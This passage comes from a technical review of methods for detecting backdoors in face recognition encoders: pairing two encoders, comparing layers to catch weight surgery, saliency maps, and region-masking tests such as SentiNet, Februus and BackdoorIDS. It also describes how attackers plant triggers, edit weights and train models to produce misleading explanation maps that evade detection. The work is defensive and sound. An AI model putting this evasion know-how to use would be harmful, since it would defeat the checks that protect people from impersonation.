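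The difference matters to someone who wants to know whether the encoder has a backdoor, but not to a guard who only wants to stop the wearer, since the alarm was correct either way. At the 5% setting, a checkerboard image is only 3.2 times as likely to raise an alarm in the backdoored pair as in the clean one, compared with 25 times at the 1% setting. The stricter threshold misses half of the attacks, but an alarm at that threshold is far stronger evidence that the encoder has a backdoor.

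Part of the excess on clean pairs must come from the patch hiding some of the face, since two encoders can depend on the hidden part to different degrees. This explanation is convincing for a checkerboard on the cheek but less so for the small square, which hides very little and still raised the alarm for 13% to 29% of images.

The difference in photographs may explain the rest. The thresholds came from FFHQ portraits, but the triggered faces came from CASIA-WebFace, and a threshold that flags 5% of one collection may flag more of the other even without a patch. Scoring the CASIA-WebFace photographs without the patch would have separated the two causes, but the published clean scores cover only FFHQ. The percentages for the small square are also rough, because they are consistent with a test on as few as 120 images. An operator can avoid the mismatch by setting the threshold with photographs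 from the camera at the gate.

The clean-pair test covered only FaceNet paired with InsightFace. Nobody knows how often two clean FaceNets would flag the same patches, so there is no control for the very low miss rates of FaceNet pairs.

### Whether stronger backdoors are easier to catch

Unnervik and colleagues expect model pairing to work best against the most successful backdoors. A perfect backdoor would give the triggered impostor exactly the victim's embedding. They simulated this by giving the two encoders in a pair photographs of different people. The scores were fairly well separated from those obtained when both encoders received the same photograph, so a perfect backdoor should be easy to detect.

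The example of Bruce Lee and Rowan Atkinson leads to a similar conclusion for a backdoor that only just works. Without the trigger, the two men were 1.32 apart in cosine distance, which is an angle of 108.7 degrees. To pass as Atkinson, Lee's photo with the trigger has to be within 0.25 of him, or 41.4 degrees, which puts it at least 108.7 − 41.4 = 67.3 degrees from Lee's ordinary photo. If the trigger doesn't affect the second encoder and the translation is exact, the pair's score can't be higher than cos 67.3° = 0.39. A working backdoor has to cause a disagreement of about this size, unless the encoder already places the impostor close to the victim.

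The measured results support the idea less clearly. The checkerboard produced more reliable backdoors than the small square, so it should have been easier to catch. It was easier to catch in four of the five pairings at the 5% setting, but harder in three of the five at the 1% setting, including both pairings with InsightFace.

This is a weak test, though. Every network in it had reached an attack success rate of 80%, which excluded the weakest backdoors, and a checkerboard lowers the score by hiding part of the face whether or not the backdoor works well. The 80% also measured success in classification, and the group's t-SNE plots showed that this doesn't guarantee that the backdoor works on embeddings. Some of the misses in the table may therefore be faces that a real system would have rejected anyway. Settling this would require counting misses only among the triggered images that match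 the victim.

### Whether one encoder has to be clean

Le Roux and colleagues object that model pairing needs at least one encoder known to be clean, which may be unrealistic for a customer who trusts no supplier. The original experiments contradict this. In the last row of the first table, both FaceNets had backdoors, and the miss rates at the 1% setting were 31.17% and 12.24%. Both rates are lower than those for any pairing of a backdoored FaceNet with the clean InsightFace.

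The comparison works only if the two encoders don't have the same backdoor. Unnervik explains that a difference in the trigger, the impostor or the victim is enough. If the triggers differ, a sticker moves the embedding in only one encoder. If the trigger is the same but the victims differ, the sticker moves each embedding toward a different person.

After an alarm, the operator knows only that at least one of the two encoders has a problem, unless one is trusted, in which case the other is at fault. Unnervik and colleagues suggest adding a third encoder to find out which one is backdoored. The operator also has a photograph that probably contains the trigger, and knows the two identities involved, because one encoder places the face near the impostor and the other places it near the victim.

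Encoders from two companies may have the same backdoor, with the same trigger and victim, if both companies trained on the same poisoned public collection. The two encoders would then agree on the wrong answer, so a customer should ask where each supplier's training images came from.

All of these experiments used one-to-one backdoors. Le Roux and colleagues suppose that model pairing also works against all-to-one backdoors, but they did not test this. The same reasoning applies, because a clean encoder has no reserved region that the trigger could move the face into.

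If they are right, pairing could also expose the accomplice, who has to enrol with the trigger. An operator who kept the enrolment photographs could run them all through a second encoder without calling anyone back. In a gallery of 10,000, the 1% setting would leave about 100 innocent people's photographs to check, whereas in the earlier estimate 370 people would have to return for new pictures. A strong pattern over the whole face is harder to detect because it can also distort a clean encoder's embeddings.

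### Comparing two layers of the same encoder

A similar comparison is possible inside a single encoder if the attacker changed only its last layer. *Facial Misrecognition Systems* (Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir, 2023) introduced such an attack, called weight surgery, which directly edits the weights of a trained network. The attacker needs only a few photographs of the people to be targeted and no access to the training data.

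Weight surgery can merge two people, so that the encoder matches one with the other, or shatter one person, so that the encoder no longer matches that person's own photographs. Both attacks work on the targets' ordinary faces without a trigger, so searching for small patterns won't detect them, and making people remove hats and stickers won't stop them.

Khan, Smith and Kulkarni (2026), in *WIP: Identifying Weight Surgery Attacks in Siamese Networks*, look for the edit by comparing the final layer with the last non-linear layer before it. They chose the earlier layer because it already distinguished pairs of photographs of the same person from pairs of different people with 99% accuracy. Weight surgery doesn't change this layer, so it still correctly classifies a pair that the final layer gets wrong.

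The defender starts with 64 pairs of photographs of the same person and 64 pairs of different people. For each pair, a program computes the cosine distance at both layers, then fits a bell curve to the distances of each type of pair at each layer. The suspect encoder itself supplies all of these distances, so the defender needs no clean model. For a new pair at distance d, the program computes a likelihood ratio at each layer:

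L = p_different(d) / (p_same(d) + p_different(d))

The two terms are the heights of the two bell curves at d. L is close to 0 if the distance is typical of one person and close to 1 if it is typical of two. The program flags the pair if

|L_final − L_earlier| ≥ γ

where the defender sets γ on clean pairs to get the desired false alarm rate.

Suppose that at the earlier layer, distances average 0.3 for the same person and 0.7 for different people, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for both. A merged pair has a distance of 0.65 there, which gives L = 0.998, so these are almost certainly two people. At the final layer, the averages are 0.3 and 0.9 with the same standard deviation, but the edit has reduced the pair's distance to 0.4, so L is below 0.00001. The two values of L differ by 0.998, so the program flags the pair.

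Khan and colleagues attacked FaceNet 2,000 separate times. Half of the attacks merged one pair of people, and half shattered four people.

| False alarm rate | Miss rate, merged people | Miss rate, shattered people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.4% | 8.0% |
| 0.01% | 7.5% | not given |
| Strictest setting (0.0016% for merged people) | 11.1% | 17.9% |

The paper's headline detection rate, over 95% at a false alarm rate of 0.001, applies only to merged people. Shattering is harder to detect because it increases the distance between a person's photographs by amounts that vary widely from pair to pair. For some pairs, the increase is too small for the two layers to produce clearly different results.

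These figures are much better than those for model pairing, but the task was easier because the defender knew which layer the attacker had edited and could compare it with the untouched layer next to it. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the test may fail if an attacker also alters earlier layers. For the same reason, it probably wouldn't detect a backdoor from poisoned training, which can change many layers at once. The test also works less well on people who look alike, because the earlier layer's output doesn't clearly show whether there is one person or two.

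Merging 40 pairs lowered accuracy on other people from 99.8% to 89.8%. An ordinary accuracy check would reveal that drop, so a careful attacker would merge only a few pairs. Khan and colleagues presented the test in April 2026 as a work in progress at HotSoS, a security symposium. Its organisers reserve that category for unpublished papers, so the figures may still change.

Some encoders are naturally somewhat resistant to weight surgery. Bowditch and colleagues (2025), in *Variance Dichotomy in Feature Spaces of Facial Recognition Systems*, found that the feature vectors of several leading pretrained models lie close to a lower-dimensional subspace, and that the attack works less well on these models. They call this a weak defence because an attacker who knows about it can overcome it.

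A customer could also compare the file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any weight does, with the one the original developer published. Khan and colleagues point out that this fails when a third party has fine-tuned the final layer for legitimate reasons, because that also changes the hash. The comparison also can't show whom an attacker targeted.

Because the attack needs no trigger, a customer can run the layer comparison before installing the encoder, using photographs of the people already enrolled. A gallery of 10,000 people contains about 50 million pairs, so even the strictest setting would produce around 800 false alarms. The comparison would also miss an enrolled person merged with an outsider, because the customer has no photograph of the outsider until that person arrives at the camera.

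## Making and reading saliency maps for a face encoder

When model pairing flags a face, a saliency map can show which part of the photograph moved the embedding towards the victim's. If that part is a sticker on one cheek, the guards know what to look for on the next visitor.

### Grad-CAM

The best-known way to draw such a map is Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed it for convolutional networks, which scan an image with many small filters. Each filter in a layer produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that records how strongly the filter responded at each place. Grad-CAM normally uses the last convolutional layer, whose filters respond to meaningful things such as parts of a face but still record where they are. The procedure for a classifier is as follows:

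1. Run the image through the network and keep the last layer's feature maps, A¹ to Aᴷ.
2. Choose a score y to explain, such as the classifier's score for one identity.
3. Compute the gradient of y for every cell of every feature map, which is how much y would rise if the number in that cell rose slightly.
4. Average these gradients over the Z cells of each feature map, which gives the map a single weight: αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ
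5. Add up the weighted feature maps and replace negative results with zero: heatᵢⱼ = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aᵏᵢⱼ)
6. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image and lay it over the image as colours.

This takes little compute, only one forward pass and part of a backward pass, but the resulting map is coarse. If the last layer has a 7 by 7 grid, each cell corresponds to a 16 by 16 pixel square of a 112-pixel crop, slightly larger than the 15-pixel patch that Le Roux and colleagues planted. The whole trigger may therefore appear as one highlighted cell out of 49. Its position is also approximate, because each cell responds to a much larger area of the image than its own square.

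### Replacing the class score with a similarity

An encoder has no class scores, so step 2 needs something else. Selvaraju and colleagues point out that y can be any output that has a gradient. Bachhawat (2024), in *Generalizing GradCAM for Embedding Networks*, uses the dot product of the image's embedding **e** and a reference **r**:

y = **e** · **r**

The reference is an embedding scaled to length 1. It can be the average embedding of several photographs of one person, the embedding of a single photograph, or the embedding of the image being examined. The other steps are the same whichever reference is used.

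In many networks, the layers after the last feature maps only average the cells and take weighted sums, so each cell adds its own vector to the embedding. The cell's heat is the dot product of that vector and the reference.

Suppose the grid has four cells and each embedding has two numbers. An impostor's enrolled face has the embedding (1, 0) and the victim's has (0, 1). The impostor puts a sticker on his cheek. The two upper cells, which contain his eyes, each add (1, 0) to the embedding. The lower left cell adds nothing, and the lower right cell, which contains the sticker, adds (−1.5, 3). The total is (0.5, 3), which has a cosine similarity of 0.99 to the victim's embedding and 0.16 to the impostor's enrolled one. The table gives the heat in each cell before Grad-CAM replaces negative numbers with zero.

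| Reference | Each upper cell (eyes) | Lower left cell | Lower right cell (sticker) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victim's face | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| The impostor's enrolled face | 1 | 0 | −1.5 |
| The photograph itself | 0.16 | 0 | 2.71 |
| The victim's face minus the impostor's | −1 | 0 | 4.5 |

With the victim as the reference, the map highlights only the sticker. With the impostor's enrolled face as the reference, the finished map highlights only his eyes, because step 5 deletes the sticker's −1.5. The map then looks normal, although the sticker is why the system no longer recognises him. An inspector who uses this reference should keep the negative values and show them in another colour.

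The photograph itself is a useful reference when the victim is unknown. The map then shows what contributed most to the embedding, regardless of whom the face resembles. The last row subtracts one reference from the other, so it shows what made the face more like the victim than like the impostor. *Adapting Grad-CAM for Embedding Networks* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2020) tested a similar difference on pictures of birds. The difference gave more accurate maps than the distance to a single picture, but less accurate maps than the paper's preferred score, the triplet loss. That loss also compares an image with one picture of the same class and one of another class, but it is zero once the gap between the two distances is large enough.

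*Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems* (2024) extends the idea to identification, where an explanation should include maps for each of the gallery images closest to the input face. This is useful to an operator who suspects an attack, because the person's real identity may rank slightly below the top match.

### Two ways to get the wrong map

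A face recognition system compares faces by cosine similarity, so it seems natural to use the cosine itself as y. But this distorts the map. For a reference of length 1, the gradient of the cosine s with respect to the embedding is

(**r** − s **e** / ‖**e**‖) / ‖**e**‖

The subtraction removes the part of the reference that lies along the embedding. In a simple network like the one above, the positive and negative values in the map then always sum to zero, and the map gets fainter as the match improves. When the reference is the photograph itself, the gradient is zero and the map is blank.

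*Visual Explanation for Deep Metric Learning* (Zhu, Yang and Chen, 2019) measured how much worse Grad-CAM locates birds in photographs when it is applied to the cosine instead of the plain dot product. It counted a map as successful if a box around the hottest area overlapped well with a hand-drawn box around the bird. Grad-CAM succeeded on 16.7% of the pictures with the cosine and 48.3% with the dot product.

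The averaging in step 4 can also hide a trigger. Some encoders give each grid cell its own weights in the final layer instead of averaging the grid, so the same feature can matter in one place and not in another. Suppose one feature map responds to a checkerboard, and in a 2×2 grid the final layer gives it a weight of 3 in the lower right cell and −1 in the other three. The average is zero, so this feature map adds nothing to the Grad-CAM saliency map, even if a checkerboard in the lower right corner dominates the embedding. An attacker's patch that was always in the same corner during training could easily lead to weights like these.

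The remedy is to multiply each cell's value by its own gradient, without averaging. Zhu and colleagues' method, activation decomposition, amounts to this for such encoders, and located 50.6% of the birds. It can also show which part of one picture matches which part of another. With a face encoder, they selected one region of a face, such as a beard, and searched for other faces that matched it there. Human raters preferred these results in 57.5% of comparisons and those of an ordinary search in 28.0%. An operator with one triggered photograph could select the sticker and search the enrolled gallery in the same way. This might find an accomplice who enrolled with the same trigger, though nobody appears to have tried it.

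Bachhawat also tested on birds. The box around the bird contained 78.9% of the heat with an averaged reference and 77.6% with the picture itself as the reference, compared with 52.2% for a map with equal heat everywhere. Since the two references gave similar results, one photograph may be enough to serve as the reference.

A map scores well on these tests if it highlights the object a person would look at. Zhu and colleagues also asked raters which of two maps was more reasonable. The correct map for a backdoored encoder looks unreasonable because it highlights a sticker instead of the face, so a high score on bird images doesn't guarantee that a method will reveal a trigger.

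### Maps from queries alone

Computing gradients requires access to the model's weights. A customer who can only send pictures to a supplier's server can still make a perturbation-based map by hiding parts of the face and recording how the similarity to the reference changes, as long as the server returns the similarity or the embeddings.

*Towards Visual Saliency Explanations of Face Verification* (2023) introduces a method of this kind called CorrRISE. It hides random parts of the face many times and computes how strongly each pixel's visibility correlates with the similarity score. Suppose the average similarity to the victim is 0.7 when the sticker is visible and 0.1 when it's hidden, while hiding the chin only lowers the average from 0.41 to 0.39. The saliency map will then have high values on the sticker and values near zero on the chin.

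Random masks produce blurry maps. *Bridging Human Concepts and Computer Vision for Explainable Face Verification* (2024) instead removes named areas of the face, either one at a time or cumulatively, and reports the result as a chart as well as a map. Cumulative removal helps when either of two areas is enough for a match, because removing only one of them changes little. The named areas don't include stickers, but it would be suspicious if removing a cheek changed the result more than removing both eyes.

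The main drawback of perturbation methods is that they are slow. *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* (2025) reports that xFace, one such method, needs 2,260 forward passes for one map. At a gate with 10,000 arrivals a day, mapping everyone would take 22.6 million passes a day, so an operator would map only the faces that had already raised an alarm.

The maps also vary in quality. The same paper scored them by how fast the similarity rises as the most salient regions are revealed, and how fast it falls as they are removed. On some faces, xFace did no better than chance. *Explainable Face Verification via Feature-Guided Gradient Backpropagation* (2024) found that perturbation maps of matching faces concentrate too much on the centre, and that maps of the differences between two people scatter over the image. Both papers promote their own alternatives, so their assessments of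 these methods may be somewhat harsh.

Covering part of a face can also add features to its embedding. In *Deep Face Decoder*, Križaj, Plesh and colleagues (2024) covered the eyes in photographs with a plain block, then used a second network to turn the embeddings back into pictures. The resulting pictures showed people in glasses. When the block covered the mouth instead, most showed open, smiling mouths. A map that shows a large effect from covering the eyes may therefore partly show the effect of putting on sunglasses, which makes the map harder to interpret if the suspected trigger is a pair of sunglasses.

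### Attention maps

Some newer encoders are transformers, which cut the crop into small squares and compute a vector for each. In every layer, each square's new vector is a weighted average of information from all the squares. The weight that square i gives to square j is

aᵢⱼ = exp(**q**ᵢ · **k**ⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(**q**ᵢ · **k**ₘ / √d)

Here **q** and **k** are vectors that the layer computes from the squares, d is the number of entries in each, and the sum runs over all squares m. An attention map shows these weights, often averaged or multiplied across layers. A 112-by-112-pixel crop divided into 8-by-8-pixel squares gives a 14-by-14 grid of 196 squares, so the map is finer than a 7-by-7 grid.

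The attention weights show where information came from, but not how it affected the embedding. A square can have a large weight and contribute a vector close to zero, or one that has little effect in later layers. The weights also don't depend on a reference, so the attention map is the same whether the inspector asks why the face resembles the victim or why it no longer resembles the impostor. A patch that attracts attention from the whole face is worth investigating. To find out whether it moved the embedding towards the victim, the inspector can arrange the squares' vectors in a grid and apply the gradient method to them, or make a perturbation map, which works with any type of encoder.

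### A face with a patch trigger

The saliency map of a triggered face is easiest to read when it highlights an area that maps of clean faces usually don't. According to Plesh, Križaj and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Interpretable Feature Directions in the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*, saliency maps for face recognition tend to highlight the eyes, nose and mouth. A hot spot would therefore stand out in the corner of the crop, where Le Roux and colleagues put their patch, or on the cheek, where Unnervik and colleagues put their checkerboard.

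Their other trigger was a small white square in the middle of the face. On a coarse map, heat on the square looks the same as heat on the nose. Comparing the map with one made from a photograph of the same person without the square may help, but Plesh and colleagues warn that these maps vary widely, so a small difference is weak evidence of a trigger.

A one-to-one backdoor should produce a less clear saliency map than an all-to-one backdoor, because the encoder has to use the impostor's face as well as the patch, and the map may highlight both. An inspector who expects only the patch to be highlighted could dismiss such a map as normal.

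### A face with a diffuse trigger

In the example with four cells, the sticker added (−1.5, 3) to the embedding. Now suppose that the trigger is a faint pattern over the whole face and that each cell adds a quarter of this, (−0.375, 0.75). The embedding is still (0.5, 3), and the system still mistakes the impostor for the victim, but neither saliency map shows the trigger as a distinct spot. With the victim as the reference, the heat is 0.75 in every cell. With the impostor's own face as the reference, it is 0.625 on the eyes and negative below, so the finished map looks as if the system recognised the man by his eyes.

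The nearest experimental evidence comes from face restoration, where a network turns a blurred or damaged photograph of a face into a sharp one. In *AS-FIBA*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors that leave the output blurry when the trigger is present. They used four nearly invisible triggers and drew Grad-CAM maps for one of the restoration networks, HiFaceGAN. The success rates below are the lowest and highest across three test sets. An attack counted as successful if the output was closer to a blurred picture than to a proper restoration.

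| Trigger | Attack success rate | Maps of clean and triggered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| WaNet (slight warping) | 69–82% | Similar, but visibly different |
| ISSBA (hidden pattern that varies by image) | 94–99% | Similar, but visibly different |
| FIBA (altered image frequencies) | 65–93% | Nearly the same |
| AS-FIBA (altered frequencies, adapted to each image) | 81–96% | Nearly the same |

The last two backdoors worked on most pictures but left the maps almost unchanged. Song and colleagues attribute this to very small changes at the point in the network where Grad-CAM computes its map. Something inside the network must have changed, since the output did, but Grad-CAM can miss the change because it reduces all the feature maps to one number per cell.

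Even the visible differences for WaNet and ISSBA would be hard to use, because the group compared a picture with a triggered copy of it, and an inspector at a gate has only the incoming picture.

It is unclear how far this applies to face recognition. A restoration network outputs an image, so there is no reference embedding, and the paper doesn't specify which score the maps explain. A backdoor in a face encoder has to move the embedding from one person to another, which may leave a larger trace than a little blur does. The maps were also compared by eye, with no count of how many matched. Still, the paper shows that a working backdoor with a diffuse trigger can produce an ordinary-looking map.

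### A map explains one picture

A saliency map explains the output for one image, so it can reveal a backdoor only if that image contains the trigger. This is the biggest limitation of saliency maps, and it applies to every kind of trigger. In the example, the impostor's ordinary photograph has no sticker, so the lower right cell adds nothing, and the map is the same whether the encoder would respond to a sticker with (−1.5, 3) or not at all. A customer with only clean photographs therefore cannot learn from saliency maps whether the encoder has a backdoor.

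The inspector therefore needs a triggered image from somewhere else, such as a suspicious group of training images or a face that raised an alarm in model pairing. A trigger search can also supply a pattern to paste onto clean faces, though the map then applies to that pattern, which may not be the attacker's trigger. Automatic tests built on maps, such as SentiNet, also need a triggered image.

### Whether maps help people find an unknown cue

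*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly et al., 2022) tested, outside face recognition, whether explanations reveal a cue that the user doesn't know about. The study planted artificial cues in training images so that the trained models verifiably relied on them. It then tested saliency maps, scores for human concepts, and lists of the most influential training images. These explanations were ineffective when the user didn't already know the cue, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. The saliency maps also sometimes pointed to a cue that the model didn't use.

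Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 backdoors in an image classifier using three types of trigger: patches, style changes across the whole image, and natural objects. They tested 16 saliency tools under ideal conditions, on images that contained the trigger, and the tools still often failed to identify it. This is worse than the coarse grid alone would suggest, and even an inspector with the right photograph can't count on a clear map.

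More recent work has concentrated on making better maps and scoring them. *FAME* (2026), for example, presents a map method for both image classification and face recognition. The survey *xAI-CV* (2025) lists several scores, including the area over the perturbation curve:

AOPC = (1/L) Σₖ (f(x) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾))

Here f(x) is the model's score for the original image, and f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) is the score after k steps of disturbing the image's hottest parts, up to L steps. Suppose a triggered face has a similarity of 0.9 to the victim, and this falls to 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1 in three steps. The AOPC is (0.7 + 0.75 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.75, so the map highlights something that the encoder uses. An inspector can use this score to decide whether to trust a map, but it doesn't measure how often people who look at maps find a planted trigger. Nobody appears to have measured that for face encoders.

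### Misleading maps

*Disguising Attacks with Explanation-Aware Backdoors* (Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger, 2023) showed that an attacker can train a model to produce misleading maps. A harmless-looking map is therefore weak evidence that a delivered encoder is safe.

A common check of a saliency method is to replace the encoder's weights with random numbers and draw the map again. According to *xAI-CV*, the method is unreliable if its map doesn't change. This check finds methods that only trace the outlines in a picture, but a method that passes can still give a misleading map for an encoder trained to produce one.

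Comparing a gradient map with a perturbation map is more informative than reading the gradient map alone. An attacker can change the gradients without changing whom the system accepts, but a perturbation map comes from the encoder's actual outputs, and the attacker needs some of those outputs to be wrong. If the gradient map highlights the eyes but the similarity to the victim drops sharply only when the sticker is removed, the inspector should trust the perturbation result. Model pairing doesn't use maps, so a misleading map doesn't affect its alarm.

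### Turning an embedding back into a face or a description

Other tools try to show what an embedding contains. None of those described here was tried on a backdoored encoder.

The decoder that Križaj and colleagues used on covered faces is a network trained to redraw a photograph from its embedding. Training it requires only photographs and their embeddings, so a customer could build one for an encoder that runs on a supplier's server. The group trained theirs on VGGFace2, a collection of 3.31 million photographs. Faces redrawn from an older encoder's embeddings kept much of the pose, accessories and background, while those redrawn from a newer encoder's embeddings lost most of these details.

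If an impostor's embedding has moved next to the victim's, the decoder should produce a face that looks like the victim's. An operator could see that this face doesn't match the person at the camera, without needing a second encoder or the victim's name. The image probably wouldn't show the trigger, because a decoder trained on ordinary faces hasn't been trained to reproduce it. An all-to-one backdoor instead moves the embedding to a region reserved for the backdoor, where the decoder might produce almost anything.

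Križaj and colleagues decoded adversarial images, which fool a model that nobody has tampered with. In their example, the attacks made a classifier mistake one person for another, yet the redrawn faces were often still identified correctly. They concluded that these attacks mainly affect the classification layer and have a limited effect on the embedding. That result doesn't apply to backdoored encoders, because a successful attack on an encoder has to change the embedding.

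Words are easier to search than pictures. *Interpreting Face Recognition Templates using Natural Language Descriptions* (Manojlovska, Ramachandra and colleagues, 2025) presents CLIP-SMU, which compares an embedding with the vectors that a language model computes from phrases such as "eyeglasses". The table gives the AUC for three attributes and two encoders. AdaFace was trained for face recognition, and SwinFace was also trained to recognise attributes and expressions. The last column gives the AUC for classifiers trained directly on AdaFace's embeddings.

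| Attribute | CLIP-SMU, SwinFace | CLIP-SMU, AdaFace | Trained classifier, AdaFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Hat | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Lipstick | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.76 |

On AdaFace, which is closer to what an airport would install, CLIP-SMU is no better than chance for lipstick. The classifiers show that the embeddings contain this information, but the descriptions miss it. The method is also limited to a fixed list of 47 attributes. Its descriptions might include a hat that served as a trigger, but the list has no phrase for a square of random pixels.

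*SCOUT* (Todorov, Rot and colleagues, 2026) removes the fixed list. It trains a network to rewrite each 512-number embedding as a combination of about 32 active features out of 8,192. A user types a phrase such as "gray beard", and the program finds a feature that is active mainly for faces that fit the phrase. It can then add that feature to an embedding and decode the result to show what changed.

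The group also added every feature, one at a time and at high strength, to the embeddings of ordinary faces. On four encoders, no feature raised the share of rejected genuine pairs by more than half a percentage point. A feature for the trigger might stand out in a backdoored encoder, because adding it would change who the system recognises. But the 8,192 features were learned from about 17 million ordinary faces, and if none of those faces has the trigger, the program is unlikely to learn a feature for it.

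## Hiding, moving and disturbing image regions to confirm a trigger

A hot spot on a saliency map doesn't prove that a face carries a trigger, because clean encoders also rely heavily on a few small areas such as the eyes. To check for a trigger, an inspector can hide the suspicious region, or paste it onto other people's faces, and see whom the system then recognises. Other tests disturb the whole picture with noise, blank squares or a second photograph and measure how the output changes, so they don't require the inspector to identify a suspicious region first.

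In the example of Bruce Lee and Rowan Atkinson, hiding the checkerboard should make Lee's photograph stop matching Atkinson and match Lee again. Hiding part of an ordinary face makes it less similar to the person's stored photograph, because less of the face is visible, but it shouldn't make the face match someone else. An inspector should therefore give more weight to a new match than to the loss of an old one.

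### Pasting the region onto other faces

*SentiNet* (2018) describes a test for patches that work on many different images. It checks one picture at a time and needs the model's weights and some clean pictures. For a face classifier, the steps are:

1. Note which identity the model gives the arriving face, and draw a Grad-CAM map for that identity.
2. Draw maps for other identities that the model finds plausible in the same picture, and leave out any area that they share with the first map. Shared areas are probably ordinary facial features.
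3. Cut out the hot area that remains and paste it onto clean photographs of other people.
4. Count how many of these photographs the model now assigns to the arriving face's identity.
5. Fill the same area with a neutral pattern, such as random noise, paste that onto the same photographs, and record the model's average confidence in its answers.
6. Compare both numbers with those for regions cut from clean pictures, and flag the face if its count is unusually high for that level of confidence.

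Replacing the patch with a neutral pattern, such as noise, tests how much of the face the patch hides. If the model remains confident with noise in the same place, the patch covers little that the model uses, so hiding the face can't explain why the predicted identity changes for many people. If confidence collapses, the patch covers so much that an ordinary piece of someone's face could have had the same effect.

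The numbers in the next table are invented. They assume a test with 100 clean photographs.

| Region cut from the arriving face | Photographs that change to its identity | Average confidence with noise instead | Most changes from any clean region at that confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small sticker | 95 | 90% | 10 |
| Eyes and nose of an ordinary face | 45 | 40% | 50 |
| Sticker over most of the face | 98 | 15% | 95 |

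The program flags the small sticker because it changes 95 identities, while a clean region of similar effect would change at most 10. It does not flag the eyes and nose, although they change nearly half of the identities. The large sticker is a real trigger, but the program may miss it because it changes barely more identities than a clean region can.

The test is weaker when the patch is large, split into scattered pieces, or different for each picture.

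An encoder has no list of identities, but an operator could count how many of the altered photographs match the same stored embedding as the arriving face. The average similarity between each photograph with and without the noise could replace confidence. A test with 100 photographs would take 200 passes through the encoder, which is practical for faces that have already been flagged. The operator would have to repeat the comparison with clean regions, because a match threshold behaves differently from a choice from a fixed list of identities.

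Pasting the region onto other people's faces would probably miss a one-to-one backdoor, because its trigger works only on the impostor's face. If model pairing has suggested who the impostor is, the operator can instead paste the region onto earlier photographs of that person. If those photographs then match the victim, the region is a trigger.

The pasting test also flags printed patterns that an attacker has designed to fool a clean model, because these can work on anyone who wears them. A positive result is enough reason to stop the visitor, but it doesn't show that the supplier delivered a backdoored encoder.

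### Removing the region and repainting the face

*Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) is designed to neutralise triggers without rejecting any images, because a self-driving car, for example, can't discard an image of a road sign. It draws a Grad-CAM map for the predicted identity, replaces the highest-scoring region with a plain box, and uses a second network to repaint the covered area. The model then classifies the repainted image.

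Repainting matters because the box alone reduced accuracy by as much as 10%. The group trained the repainting network on unlabelled pictures with boxes of random size in random places. During training, one check measured how real the whole picture looked, and another measured only the repainted area. A sensitivity setting controls how much the program removes. The group chose it once for each task, to remove as much as possible while keeping the loss of accuracy on clean pictures below two percentage points.

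The face experiments used a classifier of 170 identities from VGGFace2. The triggers were a tattoo on the face and small flags on the person's shirt, all added digitally. After repainting, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 0.00%, and accuracy on clean faces hardly changed, from 91.86% to 91.79%. When each of several triggers led to a different victim, the success rate after repainting was 0.04%.

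The method worked less well when the trigger was meant to work only for 50 of the 170 people, probably because the maps of such backdoors are less concentrated on the trigger. It lowered the backdoor's success rate from 97.95% to 15.24%. Removing a larger area would have lowered the rate further but also reduced accuracy. The backdoor also worked on up to 17.7% of pictures of people outside the chosen 50. This could help an inspector, because pasting the trigger onto pictures of people outside that group would change some of the predicted identities.

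Doan and colleagues repaired pictures without trying to label them as triggered or clean. A gate can refuse entry, so its operator could use the repainted face as a test. If the original and repainted faces match different enrolled people, a guard should check the visitor. The stable accuracy on clean faces suggests that repainting would rarely change the match for a clean face in a small classifier.

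It is harder to predict for an encoder. The flags would be irrelevant, since alignment crops away the shirt. A repainted eye or mouth is also a guess at what a typical face looks like, and a guess good enough to choose among 170 people may not pass a strict threshold. The operator shouldn't admit anyone based on the repainted picture, because part of the face is invented.

### Scoring the shape of the maps

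Pasting and repainting only help if the picture contains the trigger. Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava (2019), in *NeuronInspect*, tried to find backdoored classifiers from the shape of their heat maps, by looking for an output class whose maps are unlike those of the other classes. They scored three properties:

- **Sparse:** the heat covers few pixels.
- **Smooth:** the hot pixels form a solid area without speckles.
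- **Persistent:** the heat is in the same place from one picture to the next.

A patch trigger in a fixed position should produce all three. NeuronInspect can work on clean pictures if the map shows the gradient for each pixel, because a gradient measures how the score would respond to a change. The gradient can be high on a bare cheek if a sticker there would raise the victim's score. Grad-CAM maps miss this because they multiply the gradient by the features that are present. NeuronInspect is therefore a partial exception to the rule that maps of clean photographs can't reveal a backdoor.

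The group reported that the method was far more robust and effective than Neural Cleanse, but they tested it on handwritten digits and traffic signs, not faces. Digits and signs look much the same across pictures, which makes it easier to notice that a map stays in one place. A face classifier may also have clean identities with sparse, persistent maps, such as a person with a large birthmark or the same glasses in every photograph.

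A delivered encoder has no output classes to compare. An operator could instead draw a saliency map for the similarity to each enrolled person, but an all-to-one backdoor would stand out only after the accomplice had enrolled.

### Covering the picture square by square

*BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that works directly on embeddings. It needs only the input image and the encoder, and doesn't require a saliency map, clean images or access to the weights.

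The test relies on two effects. In the first, which the group calls attention hijacking, the encoder's embedding of a picture with a trigger depends almost entirely on the trigger, so covering a few squares elsewhere changes almost nothing. In the second, which the group calls attention restoration, the backdoor stops working once roughly half of the trigger is covered, and the embedding jumps because it now depends on the ordinary content. A clean picture's embedding drifts gradually as features are covered, because many features each contribute a little.

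The program looks for the jump as follows:

1. Divide the picture into a grid of 16 by 16 squares.
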